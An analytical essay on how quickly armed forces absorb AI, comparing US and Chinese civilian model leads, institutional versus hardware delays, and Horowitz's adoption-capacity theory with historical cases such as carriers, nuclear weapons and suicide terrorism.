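# How Fast Militaries Absorb AI, and Whether Institutions or Hardware Set the Delay

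## The steps from a civilian AI lead to military power, and what makes one of them the binding delay

Military absorption of artificial intelligence is everything an armed force must do to use AI in war apart from making it: budgeting, contracting, approval, training, doctrine (a military's official and taught account of how it fights) and reorganization. Historians and strategists studied the same work for tanks, aircraft carriers and precision-guided weapons long before they studied it for AI. AI is unusual in that civilian companies build the leading systems, sell them to the public and replace them every few months, so an armed force that wants to fight with them begins as an outside customer.

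A country's civilian AI lead is how many months its best AI systems, whoever owns them, are ahead of a rival's. Most of the debate concerns the United States' short lead over China. The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, argues that a lead of three to seven months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. If so, a country may well lead in AI models and still have a worse-equipped army than its rival.

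"Years" covers two sorts of delay, though. Absorption time is how long the institutional steps take to get from a usable civilian technology to units that fight effectively with it. Hardware time is how long it takes to build the factories, parts, machines and computing equipment that a capability requires. A government that wants its forces to have AI sooner needs to know which delay is holding them up. Comparing their lengths is not enough to tell, because some of the work happens at the same time.

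### How long the civilian lead is

Analysts usually measure the gap with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They take the best Chinese model's score and find when an American model first reached it. The research group Epoch AI found this way that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison covers models only through December 2025.

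The estimates from 2026 are all close to the same figure. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It used a method for scoring school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each test question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks gives each model a single ability score, so Chinese and American models can be plotted against time on one chart.

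On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model looked only about two months behind. The estimates differ because of the tests used. On a public mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test that CAISI built, which involved rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's two, because developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, and because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results. In July, CAISI (2026) rated a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

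Other measures compare open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. This overlaps with comparing China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two comparisons are not quite the same. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of 4 months between January and May 2026. On cybersecurity alone, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity.

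The most recent figure is also among the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, up from 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The model did not change in between, but a lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Some of the variation among estimates therefore comes from the dates on which they were made.

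Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), disagrees with all of this. It declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March and the lead changing hands several times since early 2025. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi's score was about 8 percent below the leader's, which amounted to a three-month lag. But the AI Index does conflict with Epoch AI on who has led, since Epoch AI places every frontier model since 2023 in the United States. It seems safer to believe that there is a lag of some months, because several groups found one using different tests.

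These figures cover only public models. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached a given score earlier in private, and Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs unreleased models. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one. Three to eight months is a fair range for the gap in 2026, and the worked examples below use seven.

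### From a working model to a unit that fights with it

Suppose a company releases a vision model that lets a small drone find and follow a vehicle without a radio link to a pilot. Anyone can buy the model, but an army that wants its brigades to fight with thousands of these drones still has roughly nine steps to complete.

The army needs a requirement, an official statement of what the drone must do, in what conditions and against which targets. One choice for AI is whether it must work without an internet connection, since most civilian systems rely on one. The Cipher Brief points out that an enemy would quickly cut that connection, and that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can install them in weapons or sensors. Requiring the drone's AI to work without a radio link therefore rules out much of what is on the market. In March 2026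 the US Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI for such conditions, and it is still at an early stage.

Next, a legislature has to approve the budget, usually once a year, so a technology that appears just after the vote may have to wait for the next one. Officials who want to move faster still need the funding. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but according to The Cipher Brief, the budget did not match it.

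Once they have funding, officials negotiate a contract, and the terms can matter as much as the price. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, under a $200 million contract from July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Because the civilian lead belongs to companies, a government may not be able to use it without their agreement.

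Production is the only step that consists of hardware time. It includes the airframes, motors, batteries and onboard chips, the factories that make them, and any computing equipment needed to train and run the model. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) draws on the author's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian practitioners. Steckler warns that building autonomous drones in large numbers would require replacing Chinese components, for which no substitutes yet exist.

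Testing and evaluation are formal trials that show whether a system works safely and effectively in realistic conditions. A drone that finds trucks on a sunny range may follow a decoy or lose a truck in smoke. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, said in The Cipher Brief that military AI, unlike office software, has to cope with incomplete data, deception, manipulation by an adversary and degraded communications.

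Software also needs separate security approval before it can run on a military network. Officials must be satisfied that it will not leak secrets or let intruders in. Each new version of the model is new software, so it may need approval again.

Besides training pilots, militaries have to train mechanics to maintain the drones and teach commanders what the drones can be trusted to do. Autonomy does not yet remove the need for pilots. Steckler finds that even the improving systems of 2026 need a good deal of human involvement.

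Doctrine and reorganization come last in the list, although an army can start on them early. It has to work out how a brigade with thousands of drones should attack or defend, write that down and teach it. The brigade may also need reorganizing because it has too few technicians, or a supply chain built for a hundred expensive machines when it now has to move ten thousand cheap ones. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) gives the example of the German army before and during the Second World War, which built its operations around fast armored movement and then separated its tank units from soldiers on foot so that the tanks could move fast.

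Pure software skips most of the production step. Steckler agrees that software-only tools are simpler to build and scale but expects technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems to slow them too. Estes likewise locates the difficulty in "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". Closing that gap, he says, requires clean data, secure places to run the software, clear authority to use it, auditable records, an accountable human, and connections to older systems that were not designed for such software.

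The steps also need people who understand both the model and the mission. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that this knowledge does not spread the way research does. A new algorithm appears in a public paper within months, wherever it was discovered, but the skill of fitting a general model to one army's problem stays with the engineers and officers who have done it. This is one reason to expect two countries with nearly equal models to absorb them at quite different speeds. Another is adoption capacity, the political scientist Michael Horowitz's term for the money and organizational flexibility a military has to adopt an innovation.

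### Owning a system, fielding it and being effective with it

An army owns a drone once it has taken delivery. It has fielded the drone once ordinary units have it, with permission to use it and people who can operate it. It is effective with the drone only when those units fight better than they did before, against an enemy who is trying to stop them. These stages can be years apart, and an army can stay at either of the first two indefinitely.

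Daniels uses the example of aircraft carriers. Before the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies both had carriers and aircraft that were advanced for their day. He attributes the American advantage to new ways of operating and new structures, which moved naval war away from the battleship. Historians might object that this understates what the Japanese navy achieved, since it attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers acting together, and that American shipyards also contributed to the result. Even so, the two navies had similar equipment, and what they could do with it depended on how they organized it.

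Andrew Marshall directed the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, for decades. In a memorandum that Daniels quotes, he wrote that technology makes a military revolution possible, but "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop", often along with new organizations. Daniels divides the process into technological change, the evolution of military systems, operational innovation and organizational adaptation. By these measures, as of December 2022, AI had produced rapid technical progress and a broad but shallow set of military systems. It had done little to change how the United States or China planned to fight, and neither country had reorganized its forces around it.

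AI has improved enormously since then, so the 2022 verdict on the technology is out of date, though the verdict on organization is less so. In August 2026 Steckler found that American military AI still consisted mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools had greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but they had not brought strategic success or fundamentally changed how America fights. Without the later steps, fielding a system only lets a force do more of what it already did.

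A comparison of two countries therefore has to use the same endpoint for both. Announcements tend to mark ownership, meaning a signed contract or a first delivery. Absorption time, as defined above, runs until the units are effective, which is much harder to observe from outside.

### Which step is the binding delay

If the nine steps came strictly one after another, the total delay would be their sum, and a month saved anywhere would bring the finished capability forward by a month. They do not. An army can write doctrine and train instructors on prototypes while a factory is still going up. A simple model captures this:

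total time = S + max(H, P)

S is the time needed for the paperwork that must come before building (the requirement, the budget and the contract). H is the time needed to build the hardware. P is the time needed to prepare the force through testing, security approval, training, doctrine and reorganization, which happens alongside the building. The formula uses max(H, P), the longer of the two, because a brigade needs both its drones and its preparation before it can fight well.

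In a hypothetical case, S is 24 months, H is 18 and P is 30, so the total is 24 + 30, or 54 months. If the government spends heavily on factories and halves the hardware time to nine months, the total is still 54, because the drones sit in a warehouse until the force is ready for them. If the government instead halves the preparation time to 15 months, the total falls to 24 + 18, or 42 months.

That second reform removed 15 months of preparation but brought the capability forward by only 12, because after the first 12 months of savings, preparation took no longer than building the drones. The remaining three months of savings left the army waiting for drones. Hardware had become the binding delay, meaning the only stage that would bring the finished capability forward if shortened.

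| Invented case (months) | S | H | P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 18 | 30 | 54 |
| Half the hardware time | 24 | 9 | 30 | 54 |
| Half the preparation | 24 | 18 | 15 | 42 |
| Half the paperwork | 12 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| Software with nothing to build | 24 | 0 | 30 | 54 |

Neither H nor P overlaps with the paperwork, S, so each month cut from S shortens the total delay by a month, whichever of H and P is longer. Strictly, then, only H or P can be the binding delay, and S is added to it. But S is institutional too, so even in the 42-month case with the shorter preparation, where hardware binds, institutions account for 24 of the 42 months. Evidence that factories are the bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out long delays from procurement rules.

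The last row of the table slightly overstates the delay for software, which would probably need less paperwork and retraining than a fleet of drones. But it shows why a capability with no hardware delay could still take years.

When H and P are equal, say at 30 months each, halving only one of them does not shorten the overall delay. A government that tries the two reforms one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither works.

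Real programs are more complicated than the formula. Some final trials need drones from the actual production line, so they can't start until the factory is running. If such trials took six months, the hardware branch of the invented case would grow from 18 months to 24, which is still shorter than the 30 months of preparation. A longer delay of this kind could change which branch is longer. The result could also change if a government paid for factories before signing the main contract, because H would then overlap with S. Project managers handle these complications by tracing the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another, and the formula is the simplest version of that method.

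Shortening a step can also delay effectiveness. If an army skips its trials, P appears shorter and fielding may come sooner, but soldiers who have seen a drone chase the wrong truck will not use it. Steckler recommends modernizing testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, arguing that trust in the systems will determine how widely people use them.

We can't tell from these numbers which delay binds for any actual army. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, but Dotterrer observes in his Modern War Institute essay that scarce materials and precision equipment have kept the number of nuclear states small. He thinks AI is different because the ideas spread freely and the equipment is sold commercially, so the contest depends on who turns an available capability into a fielded system fastest. Whether he is right depends on the real values of H and P.

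### From a civilian lead to a fielded lead

The fielded lead is how far one side's forces in service are ahead of the other's, as distinct from its laboratories. It follows from the civilian lead and the two absorption times:

fielded lead = civilian lead + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

Suppose the leader's companies are seven months ahead of the rival's, but the leader's military takes 48 months to absorb a new technology and the rival's takes 36. The leader would then field the technology five months after the rival (7 + 36 − 48 = −5).

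Suppose the leader's companies produce a new ability in month 0, and its forces can fight with it in month 48. The rival's companies reach the same ability in month 7, and its forces can fight with it 36 months later, in month 43, five months before the leader's. The leader falls behind militarily if its delay exceeds the rival's by more than its civilian lead, which is seven months here. The 36- and 48-month delays are invented and don't describe any actual country.

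If the leader's military still takes 12 months longer to absorb AI, a civilian lead of three months would leave it nine months behind in the field, and a lead of eight months would leave it four months behind. Only a lead like the 14-month gap that Epoch AI recorded at its widest would put it ahead, by two months. The much-discussed disagreement over the size of the model gap therefore changes the answer by a few months in either direction. An error about absorption could easily be larger, because few people could say with confidence whether a given army needs three years or four.

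The formula assumes that each side uses its own models, which may not hold. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, although Congress has banned the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's. Chinese developers may also copy American models by theft or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If the rival's forces could use the leader's models on the day of their release, the civilian lead would give the leader's army no advantage, and in the invented case that army would be 12 months behind (0 + 36 − 48).

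It also assumes that both sides need the same level of ability. Many military jobs may not need the best model. Estes told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, operational data and integration with command systems. If the drone needs only a kind of vision that both countries have had for years, both armies could have started at the same time, and the leader is again 12 months behind, however far ahead its best models are. For a task that does need the best available model, as breaking into a well-defended network might, the seven months would count in full.

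Model size also matters because a drone cannot carry a data center. In the Modern War Institute essay, Dotterrer estimates that frontier abilities take up to twelve months to become available on consumer-grade hardware. This delay cancels out of the formula if both sides take equally long to shrink their models, but if one side is better at running models on small chips, the difference has to be included.

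Forces that take 36 or 48 months to absorb a technology fight with what their laboratories produced three or four years earlier, so the civilian gap that matters for them is the one from that time. With these invented absorption times, the estimates from late 2026 apply to the forces of about 2030. Where hardware is a country's binding delay, absorption time understates how long the capability takes, so the total time from the earlier formula should replace it for that country.

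### How old the models in service are

So far the clock has measured the first arrival of a new kind of capability. Once the drones are in service, the army faces a different and recurring delay, because the model inside them goes out of date while companies keep releasing better ones. If the army replaces the model on a fixed schedule, then

average age of models in use = approval time + half the replacement interval

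Suppose approval starts on the day a model comes out. When approval ends, the model's age equals the time approval took. The model keeps aging until it is replaced, so its average age while in use is the approval time plus half the interval between replacements.

If approval takes 12 months and the model is replaced every 12 months, the average age of the model in service is 12 + 6, or 18 months. It is a year old on its first day of service and two years old on its last. If approval takes one month and the model is replaced every three months, the average is 1 + 1.5, or 2.5 months. These schedules are also illustrations, but the faster one has some basis. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the Pentagon has directed its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release, though the directive does not show that anyone has met that target. Raschka's dates put the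 releases of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks apart.

Fast approval alone is not enough to keep an army's models current. If approval takes one month but the army replaces its model only once a year, the model in use is seven months old on average, which is as long as the civilian lead in the example. Slow approval with frequent replacement is worse. If approval takes 12 months and the army replaces its model every three months, the average age is 13.5 months.

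For two forces that already have the same drones and differ only in how they update them, these ages can replace the absorption times in the formula for the fielded lead. If the civilian leader uses the slow schedule and its rival uses the fast one, the leader's fielded lead is 7 + 2.5 − 18 = −8.5 months. The leader is therefore 8.5 months behind in the field on average, despite having better laboratories.

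## Adoption-capacity theory: money and the ability to reorganize

One army may need 48 months to absorb a technology that another absorbs in 36, even if both can buy the same equipment. Adoption-capacity theory is meant to explain such differences. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Rich states usually have the money but are often worse at reorganizing, because a force that has succeeded with one method is full of people who have built their careers on it.

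### What the theory tries to explain

The theory covers only what Horowitz calls major military innovations. Hoejer (2018), summarizing the theory in a *Book Review* for the Yale Review of International Studies, an undergraduate journal, defines one as a large change in the conduct of warfare that matters to leading militaries and aims to get more power out of the capabilities they have. A better rifle sight would not qualify, nor would a new kind of ship until a navy used it to fight differently.

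Each innovation has a "demonstration point", the first time its use shows other countries roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons this was the bombing of Hiroshima. After the demonstration point, other states have to respond. They can try to adopt the innovation or counter it. They can also respond through diplomacy, by joining with others against the first mover, allying with it (political scientists call this bandwagoning) or becoming neutral.

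Horowitz asks how widely and quickly adoption spreads after that point. This period starts later than absorption time, which begins as soon as a usable civilian technology exists. The first mover may go through years of trial and error before any demonstration.

### How Horowitz measures money and organization

Financial intensity is how much an innovation costs to adopt. It depends mostly on the price of each unit of hardware, but also on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives railways as an example (Horowitz, 2018). They let nineteenth-century armies move troops much faster, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks spread around the world and no country could easily keep an advantage. Stealth aircraft have no civilian customers, and few countries have managed to copy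 them.

Organizational capital is harder to measure. The idea comes from business research, where one way to estimate it is to subtract the value of a firm's physical assets from its stock-market value. Horowitz describes organizational capital as a stockpile of assets for responding to change, visible in doctrine, education and training. Armies have no share price, so he estimates it from three indicators.

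One factor is experimentation, or how much of its budget a force spends on trying out ideas that might upset its existing methods. Another is how narrowly the force defines its critical task, or what it believes it is for. Horowitz judges this from internal documents and finds that the US Marine Corps defines its purpose more broadly than the US Army does. A force that confuses its purpose with a favorite method finds it hard to change the method. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010), which tests part of the theory, uses the US Army in Vietnam as an example. The Army was so committed to overwhelming firepower that it measured progress by counting bodies and struggled to learn counterinsurgency.

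The last indicator is organizational age. Older organizations have more layers of officials who can block a change, and more members whose standing depends on current practices. Horowitz measures the age of a country's armed forces by the years since its last regime change or defeat in a major war, presumably because either shock can break up an old hierarchy. By this count, the German army was 22 years old at the Battle of France in 1940, or seven if the Nazi takeover counts as a regime change. The French army was about 70. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had the new way of using them together.

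Horowitz also estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first mover. If that organization was young, experimental and broad in its aims, he rates the requirement as high. This method is rather fragile, since a flexible organization could also be the first to do something easy.

A state that tries to adopt an innovation should succeed only if it meets both requirements:

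money available ≥ money required, and organizational capital ≥ organizational capital required

A surplus of money does not make up for a limited ability to reorganize, or vice versa. A rich navy can buy ships and still fail to fight well with them if it does not reorganize to use them.

### What high and low demands predict

An expensive innovation spreads slowly because few states can pay for it, and the powers that are already rich gain most, while small states and even armed groups can adopt a cheap one. When an innovation requires a force to reorganize, rivals cannot catch up just by spending money, so the first mover keeps its advantage longer. The first mover may well be a newcomer, since newcomers have less to reorganize.

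| Money | Reorganization | Who adopts, and how fast | Who gains | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few, slowly | Rich states that can also reorganize, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | States that can pay, faster as the price falls | The existing major powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | A fair number of powers, at moderate speed | Rich newcomers, to some extent | Battlefleet warfare |
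| Low | High | Nimble actors of any size, unevenly | Newcomers, at the expense of established powers | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Almost anyone who wants it, quickly | Nobody for long | None of the four |

Blitzkrieg, the German combination of fast armor and air support, was a cheap but disruptive innovation. Horowitz predicts that such innovations "will spread haltingly", in a passage of the book that the writer JJ Sutherland quotes.

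Non-adopters respond differently depending on whether they lack money or the ability to reorganize. A state that lacks money can look for a cheaper weapon that defeats the expensive one, or seek protection from an ally that has the expensive one. A state that has the money but cannot reorganize is in a more awkward position because it may buy the equipment and mistakenly believe it has adopted the innovation. Neutrality is an option mostly for states with no pressing enemy. Horowitz notes that terrorist groups cannot choose it because their purpose is to fight an opponent.

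### Carriers, nuclear weapons, battleships and suicide bombing

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at battleship warfare, and at first it wanted carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleship guns. Having to compete for money inside a single air service also hurt British naval aviators. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they realized that a carrier could be a moving airfield that struck on its own. *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* describes their doctrines as developing along parallel, slightly different lines.

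After the Second World War, more countries had aircraft carriers than could fight with them. A carrier force has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with other vessels. According to Horowitz, the Soviet Union tried for decades to build such a force and failed, and China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent in 2018. Most countries did not try. Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz's finding that submarines and anti-ship missiles became a "vastly more preferred strategy" for most of these countries. Others gave up competing at sea or allied with the United States.

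Hoejer objects that Horowitz defines the adoption of carrier warfare so strictly that France does not qualify, although its navy operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, a carrier that launches aircraft by catapult. The objection is a good one, because sorting navies into adopters and non-adopters hides those that got most of the way, and a partial capability may be all that a medium-sized power wants. But it does not explain the failure of the Soviet Union, which had both the motive and the industry to adopt carrier warfare.

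Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require little organizational change, because even a crude bomb is powerful and using one takes comparatively little skill. Horowitz found that the expense limited their spread and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built them relied on American protection instead and accepted alliance obligations in return. He also expected the barrier to fall as knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience. A country can also build up a nuclear program gradually.

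North Korea is the obvious problem for the theory because it is one of the world's poorest countries and has a nuclear arsenal. Falling costs explain part of this. The rest is probably explained by how badly its government wanted the bomb, which fits Hoejer's point that states vary greatly in how much of their income they will spend on weapons, and that the theory does not explain why. South Korea could afford nuclear weapons far more easily, but it gave up its program once the United States extended its protection.

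Battlefleet warfare, the use of fleets of all-big-gun steel battleships, began with Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. Horowitz rates its demands for both money and reorganization as medium. The new ship was so much better than its predecessors that Britain's large fleet of older battleships lost much of its value. Germany fell behind at first but then gained on Britain, partly because it had no such fleet to replace. The innovation narrowed Britain's lead, but Britain still had more of the new battleships in 1914.

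Suicide terrorism is by far the cheapest of the four, with Horowitz citing an estimate of $150 for a bomb. The organizational demands are much greater, because a group must find people who will kill themselves, train them without the usual lessons on escape and interrogation, and accept the loss of members it has trained. Hezbollah ran the first sustained campaign, starting in 1982, the year it formed, before it had settled habits. Older groups that had done well with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt the tactic.

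There are enough terrorist groups to test the theory statistically. Horowitz started with 823 groups from the years 1968 to 2006 and kept the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. He defined a group's age as the number of years from its founding to 2006. His simplest model amounts to this:

chance of adopting = σ(−0.407 − 0.066 × age)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that the US government's testers used to score AI models. Hamas, which dates from 1988, has an age of 18 and a predicted 17 percent chance of adopting suicide attacks. The Provisional IRA has an age of 37 and a predicted chance of 5 percent. The effect of age shrinks but remains statistically significant when Horowitz controls for the groups' motives, regions and links to Al Qaeda.

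His fullest model estimates the effect of age separately for religious and nonreligious groups. A religious group had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting in its first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For nonreligious groups, the chance in the first five years never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz thinks one reason for the difference between the groups is that religious networks spread the know-how. In 1992, for example, Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and Hezbollah apparently trained some of them there. If he is right, flexibility does little for an organization that has nobody to learn from.

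### The dispute over suicide terrorism

Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2014) reanalyzed this case in *The Spread of Military Innovations* and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015).

Their most damaging criticism concerns how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted every group's founding year from 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year is therefore counted as 23 years old, although it never had time to develop a bureaucracy. The variable measures how recently a group formed. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after September 11, 2001, when the tactic was famous and the war on terror may have been creating groups that wanted to use it. Youth and adoption could therefore be correlated in these data even if bureaucracy had no effect.

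Horowitz answered that the relevant difference is whether a group began before or after the tactic's debut in 1981, since earlier groups had existing methods to give up. That is a reasonable reading of his theory, but it doesn't solve the problem, because groups that formed later also saw more suicide attacks and had more chances to imitate them. He ran new tests that accounted for when each group stopped operating and excluded groups that had ended before 1987. The Gillis point out that these tests help correct for differences in exposure but don't account for the groups that September 11 may have produced.

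They also argued that size is a better proxy for inflexibility than age, because the business research behind the theory is largely about big firms' trouble with disruptive change. Horowitz called size inappropriate for testing his theory, although a footnote in his own article had suggested that larger groups might be less likely to adopt. When the Gillis tested size, they found that it had either no effect on adoption or a positive one. This result is weak evidence for or against the theory. As Horowitz objected, their categories put a group of 100 members together with a group of 1,000. A large membership might also make recruiting bombers easier while making change harder.

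The Gillis' own explanation is that groups turn to suicide attacks when their enemies are too strong for ordinary ones. They measured enemy strength by mechanization, the number of tanks and other armored vehicles an army has per hundred soldiers. Groups that faced more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks, and when the analysis included mechanization, adoption-capacity theory's key variable was not statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that the number of tanks is irrelevant because bombers mostly attack fixed sites such as police stations, and that the data end in 2001, before the decade in which suicide attacks were most frequent. The Gillis conceded that the measure is imperfect, but added that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks were against security or political targets, which usually have guards.

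Culture may matter too. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (Braun and Genkin 2014) argues that collectivist cultures make it easier to recruit attackers. None of this rules out an organizational effect. But Horowitz assumed that every terrorist group was interested in suicide bombing, and some of the groups he counted as unable to adopt it may not have wanted to.

The suicide-terrorism statistics are therefore weak evidence for the theory. Its broader claim is better supported, and the Gillis accept it. In a separate article, they found that organizational challenges limit the spread of drone warfare. The history of carriers also does not depend on the disputed numbers. For national militaries, Horowitz restarts the age count after a defeat or a change of regime, so he avoids counting defunct organizations as if they were still aging.

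Age is a doubtful guide even for national militaries. *Imitation Game* (Laksmana 2019) compares Japan between 1868 and 1912 with Indonesia during the Cold War. Both started with a new regime, so both had young armed forces by Horowitz's count. Japan rebuilt its forces on Western lines within a few decades, while Indonesia's changed little despite having thousands of American-trained officers. Laksmana attributes much of the difference to officers' careers and education. About half of 684 Japanese generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, and those who did were more likely to reach the top ranks. Only about 16 percent of 677 Indonesian army generals had any American education or training, and it did not help their careers.

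Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but promotion records have a practical advantage over age because anyone can examine them before a reform succeeds or fails. This reduces the danger, which Hoejer sees in the theory, of concluding that a military lacked organizational capital merely because it failed to adopt something.

### Where different uses of AI fall on the two scales

Horowitz compares AI to electricity, which makes many other inventions possible. He expects the military innovations to be particular ways of fighting with AI, not AI itself. These uses differ in how much money and organizational change they require, so the theory makes no single prediction for AI as a whole.

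An army needs little money and little reorganization to adopt a general office model, the kind that drafts reports and writes code. Training one takes very expensive computing equipment, and in 2018 Horowitz left open whether this would keep most countries out. Companies have since paid for the equipment, and an army can rent a model or download one that is a few months behind the best. A staff officer who uses one keeps the same job and rank. The theory therefore predicts that such models will spread quickly and give nobody a lasting advantage. A government that insisted on training its own leading model would pay much more, and few could afford to.

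Targeting software is harder to classify. Project Maven, an American program to analyze drone video automatically, performs much the same task as software that tags vacation photos. Horowitz considered it easy to absorb because it speeds up existing work and does not threaten anyone of high status, though military versions need extra protection against hacking and deception, which raises their cost. Software that coordinated a whole battle at machine speed would be harder to absorb because it has few civilian counterparts and would require new specialists and new rules for promoting them. Successive upgrades could turn a product that began as an aid to analysts into one that requires a different kind of headquarters.

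The drones in a mass force are cheap individually and use many commercial parts, but fielding them requires major reorganization. Horowitz expected swarms to challenge the preference for a few expensive aircraft and the status of the people who fly them. He pointed to the US Navy, which passed over an armed, stealthy drone based on its X-47B prototype and bought the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed jets. The Navy may have had good reasons for wanting a tanker, so its choice does not prove resistance. Still, the theory places drone forces in the same row of the table as suicide terrorism, where small or new forces move early and established ones adopt haltingly or look for countermeasures.

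Quantity complicates this prediction. Hoejer remarks that the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, and a theory based only on whether a force has adopted something would treat them alike. An army with 500 drones and an army with 500,000 could both count as adopters. Fielding 500,000 takes factories, a steady supply of parts and a far bigger budget, so the hardware time can be long even when each drone is cheap.

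Adoption-capacity theory explains who adopts an innovation, and how widely it spreads, better than it predicts how many years adoption will take. Its predictions are comparisons, such as "slower" or "longer", and Horowitz gives no way to convert a score for organizational capital into months. The theory can explain why the American and Japanese navies mastered carriers and the Soviet navy failed, but nobody in 1918 could have used it to predict how many years the successful navies would need.

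Even comparisons between countries can be uncertain. Horowitz thinks the leading military power, here the United States, runs the greatest risk of failing to adapt, but his measure of age hardly separates it from China. China's last change of regime was in 1949, and the American figure depends on whether Vietnam counts as a major war that the country lost. Even if the theory is right that the American military absorbs AI more slowly, it cannot establish whether the difference is larger than a civilian lead of seven months.

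## AI as a general-purpose technology: the comparison with electricity

Adoption-capacity theory is about how much money and reorganization a single innovation, such as the aircraft carrier, demands. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, then at the AI company DeepMind, think that theories built on single weapons miss the technologies that change war most. In *Engines of power* (2023), they put electricity and the computer in this class and argue that AI probably belongs there too. Scholars have largely ignored electricity's military role. Ding and Dafoe (2021) noted in an earlier draft that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity.

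### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it has three properties. It keeps improving for a long time. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it, and for many different purposes. (Screws meet only half of this definition, since nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things.) It also has strong complementarities, meaning that its full benefits come only when other technologies and ways of working change along with it.

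Ding and Dafoe don't count aircraft engines as a general-purpose technology because, although the engines have improved enormously and have civilian uses, they do little except propel aircraft. Ding and Dafoe also point out that people speak of the electrification or computerization of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines.

"Engines of Power" predicts that the military effects of a general-purpose technology will be broad, delayed and partly indirect. They are broad because the technology has many uses across a whole force, most of them not weapons, and this also makes the effects hard to foresee. They are delayed because each use needs its own supporting inventions, skills and reorganization. They are partly indirect because the technology also makes civilian industry more productive, which can then make more and better arms.

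### Why the first factory motors changed so little

Factories show the delay most clearly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a steam-powered factory, where one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines stood in rows along the shafts, even if the work would have been faster in another order.

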